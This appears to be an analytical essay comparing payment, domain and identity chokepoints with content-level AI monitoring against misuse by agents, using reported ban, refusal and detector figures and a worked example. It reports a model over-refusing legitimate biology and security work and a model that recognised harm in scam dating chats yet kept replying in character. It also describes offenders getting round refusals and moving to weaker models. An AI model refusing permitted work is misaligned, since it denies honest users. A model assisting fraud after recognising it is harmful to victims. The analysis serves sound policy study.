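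Hacking is harder to judge, since security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic widened what it calls the "safety margin" for its Claude Fable 5 model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The safeguards pass other requests to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions, including those where the block was correct. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers tried 30 publicly known ways around the safeguards. This finding doesn't cover attacks spread over many messages.

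The wider margin made the model less useful to some honest users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long agent work. The testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly all of their biology and cybersecurity questions. Such tests contain far more specialist questions than ordinary use does, but a biologist or security tester might ask such questions every day. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5.

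Published rates can also depend heavily on how researchers count alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector that can refer doubtful cases to a person. In a single run, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.7% of harmless requests if referrals count as alarms, but caught 0.8% and wrongly flagged 1.5% if only outright blocks count. It referred 68.5% of all traffic, and few companies could afford enough reviewers to check that much.

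Account bans have error rates too, but they are hard to calculate. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Customers filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, or about 11%. Those 42,000 are only 0.4% of all bans, but most banned customers never appealed, and some of them might have won. The bans also include people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so not every ban was for fraud or an attack.

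None of these figures gives the share of real offenders that monitoring catches, because a provider can only guess how many it has overlooked.

### What monitoring overlooks

Some misuse looks harmless in each exchange, such as the small tasks in the Chinese espionage campaign and the chats on the fake dating apps. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the dating conversations that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it still replied in character.

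Offenders also do part of their work outside the AI service. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for posing as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. Several of the operators also used social media accounts and other tools.

Anthropic began reviewing one case of misuse after a tip from outside investigators who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. A Russian-speaking operator was using Claude every day to write material for a radio station that Wagner had created in the Central African Republic, and most of the material read like the work of a local journalist. Claude refused the operator's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants, but the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

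Stricter monitoring can also send offenders to weaker models. Anthropic says employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities because the safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, both of which they considered less guarded. An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids provider monitoring altogether.

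### Five differences

The table sets the two approaches side by side. The recovery costs come from the invented scheme that earns $500 a day.

| | Chokepoints | Content-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the company observes | Names, payments, domains, machines and complaints | Prompts, answers, and whatever actions pass through its model |
| When it can act | When a customer applies or pays, and later when complaints arrive | While the agent is working, or after an investigation |
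| Which misuse it misses | Harm without a suspicious purchase or payment, and offenders using someone else's identity | Harm made up of ordinary-looking steps, and agents on models that no provider can see |
| What a mistake costs an honest customer | Possibly a bank account, a website or a livelihood | Usually a refused answer, sometimes an account |
| What an offender spends to recover | From $4.50 for a domain to $8,500 for a merchant account | Another attempt after a refusal, or about $41 after a ban |

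Automatic monitoring can interrupt a fast attack sooner than a bank or human investigators can. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A classifier could have blocked the attacker's requests during that time, whereas a bank would have had nothing to examine until somebody tried to collect a ransom. Human investigation is also slower, and staff took ten days to map the Chinese espionage campaign.

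Some chokepoints have an advantage over content-level monitoring because offenders find it harder to recover from them. Even when a monitor catches an offender, the provider's main punishment is to close the account, which is easy to replace. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. If identity checks had made each account harder to replace, the same bans would have disrupted Alibaba more.

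### Ten million sessions

In an invented example, a model provider uses both its own monitor and a separate payment check. It handles 10 million sessions, each by a different person, and 100 of these people are offenders. The monitor catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The payment check catches 80% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose for now that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

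| Rule for refusing service | Offenders stopped | Innocent people stopped | Offenders as a share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor objects | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The payment check objects | 80 | About 100,000 | 0.08% |
| Both object | 72 | About 100 | 42% |
| Either objects | 98 | About 110,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber the offenders it flags by more than 100 to 1. Keeping only the cases that the payment check also flags removes 99% of the false alarms, but it also drops 18 of the 90 flagged offenders. At ten minutes per case, a human investigator would need about 1,700 hours to review everything the monitor flags and about 29 hours to review the cases that both checks flag.

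Real checks are unlikely to be independent. The monitor might flag a freelance security tester for asking about break-ins, and she might also fail the payment check because clients abroad pay her at irregular intervals. If 10% of the innocent people flagged by the monitor also fail the payment check, instead of 1%, about 1,000 of them lose service and offenders make up only 7% of those stopped. If all 10,000 fail it, the payment check clears 18 offenders and no innocent people. The payment check's overall error rate could be 1% in all three cases, so a company can't tell from the two published rates how useful the combination is.

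A skilled offender may get past both checks. If the ten offenders the monitor misses are all among the 20 the payment check misses, a provider that refuses service only when both checks flag a customer stops 80 offenders rather than 72. But refusing service when either check flags a customer then stops only 90, the same as the monitor alone, while the payment check adds about 100,000 innocent people to those refused.

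The payment check also can only catch offenders whose payments look unusual. If 30 of the 100 offenders were spies with ordinary-looking payments, and the check caught 80% of the other 70, a rule that blocked people only when both checks objected would stop only about 50 offenders.

The harm from each mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. Suppose each unnecessary refusal by the monitor wastes $5 of a customer's time, so 10,000 of them cost $50,000. If 100 honest sellers lose their merchant accounts, and each pays the same $8,500 as a fraudster would for a replacement, they lose $850,000 in total. A payment company should therefore require much stronger evidence before closing an account than a model provider needs before refusing to answer a question.

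### Where each approach does better

Chokepoints have a clear advantage when an offender's messages look innocent or can't be monitored. The fake-shop operator could run an open-weight model at home and never send a prompt to a provider. A single test purchase would still identify his merchant account, without anyone having to read his messages or those of thousands of honest shopkeepers.

Model providers have begun to rely on access controls where monitoring is weakest. Anthropic describes biology projects that could have led to either medicines or poisons, and concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell which the customer intends. It believes the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is to limit them to trusted users and keep enough data to notice misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical"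 level of hacking ability. OpenAI planned to strengthen its monitoring for Astra and initially restrict the most advanced security work to a group of testers.

The case for monitoring is stronger where no money changes hands, or where the harm comes before the money. Of the two, only monitoring could interrupt a spy who already has a server and an account. It can also catch a scheme in preparation. Anthropic often sees influence campaigns while their operators are still choosing targets and writing material, whereas a social media company usually sees them only once posts are circulating. Most of the campaign material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention. Early bans may be part of the reason, but many such campaigns fail to find an audience anyway.

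Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its agent's intrusion into Hugging Face. This is some evidence for monitoring, but showing that a safeguard would have stopped a known attack is easier than showing that it will stop a new one.

A fair comparison would apply a monitor and a payment check to the same agent schemes, then count the harm each prevented and the honest people each stopped. Chocron and colleagues, Gardhouse and colleagues, and the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI don't do this, so they offer no direct evidence on which approach works better against agents. Comparing separate studies doesn't solve the problem, because they measure different things. The studies of PayPal and booters counted payments and attacks. Tests of classifiers count how often a determined tester gets a forbidden answer, which is weak evidence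 of how many crimes a refusal prevents.

### Protecting the targets

A company that fixes the weaknesses in its own systems doesn't have to know who is attacking it, how they pay or which model they use. According to Martin, the NCSC says good security practice could have prevented nearly all the agent attacks it has seen. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Agents mainly search faster and more thoroughly, so they may take only minutes to find a forgotten key that nobody had noticed for years.

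This is a strong argument for spending money on protecting targets first, especially against attackers who use open-weight models. Suppose agents attack 1,000 organisations and get into 50. At €2 per attack, the cost of the break-in in the Dutch laboratory test, each success costs the attacker €40. If better security protected 45 of those 50, each success would cost €400. Many criminals could still afford that, but there would be 45 fewer victims.

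But the NCSC's statement covers only the attacks the agency knows about. Current tools are noisy, and the agency would be less likely to learn of a quiet attack that used an unknown weakness. It has also become more worried. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026, warns that progress in the leading models changes the risks for every organisation. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

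Defenders were already struggling to keep up with known weaknesses. Chocron and colleagues note that submissions to the main public catalogue of software flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The American agency that adds details to these records processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. A small town council may know what good practice requires but have no one to do it.

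Fraud is different because the victim often has no technical weakness to fix. A lonely person who pays to keep talking to a fake admirer can learn to be more suspicious, but some of the best protection comes from a bank that delays the payment and asks questions, so protecting the target again depends on a chokepoint.

Good security can also make the other controls work better. The political hacker who used stolen API keys built a tool that mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners, which made his harder to pick out. When a company protects its keys, attackers can't use them to get around identity checks and account reviews.

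### Sharing signals between companies

In the worked example, someone has to know that both checks raised a flag. The model provider and the bank are usually different companies, and neither knows what the other has seen. A provider might notice that one customer's agents send the same excuse about late parcels for 300 shops. The registrar could confirm that the same person bought all 300 domains in an hour, and the bank could see that buyers keep asking for refunds. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a closer look.

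Companies already share some information. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities behind the dating apps in their stores, and evidence that the apps hid some features during store review. It also notified other AI companies whose models had supplied images and suggested replies. These companies could then examine their own customers, as the online platform did when it used information from British banks to find more fraudulent advertisements.

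The law makes sharing information easier within an industry than between industries. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions that tell each other about suspected money laundering, but a model provider or registrar normally isn't one. A bank also can't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, even when that would help a provider. Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gives banks and certain other regulated firms some protection when they share information to prevent economic crime. It doesn't give the same protection to an ordinary model provider or registrar, and data protection law still applies.

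European data protection law accepts preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but a company may share only what is necessary and must weigh the customer's interests. The law also restricts some fully automated decisions and the use of data about criminal offences. A list of domains used in a fraud should therefore be much easier to share than a customer's conversations or an accusation against a named person.

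A company that receives a tip also needs a reason to act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it. A provider that follows the code has reason to welcome a bank's warning, but the code does not require the bank to consider warnings from the provider.

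The canary searches that Chocron and colleagues propose would involve less sharing, because each provider would search its own logs. Users wouldn't have to register their agents in advance, and the provider would record each request for later audit and limit how many an authority could make. Investigators can already trace individual cases by collecting records from several companies. But each case takes time and separate permissions, which is a serious problem when agents cause many incidents at once.

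Sharing can also spread mistakes. If banks closed accounts whenever a provider warned them about a customer, the 10,000 customers the monitor wrongly flags in the worked example would lose their bank accounts. The bank's decision would add no information, because it would only repeat the provider's. If the bank instead checked its own records after a warning, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, about 100 innocent customers would fail both checks. Those customers would still need to know why the bank had closed their accounts, and they would need a way to appeal to a person who could see both companies' evidence.
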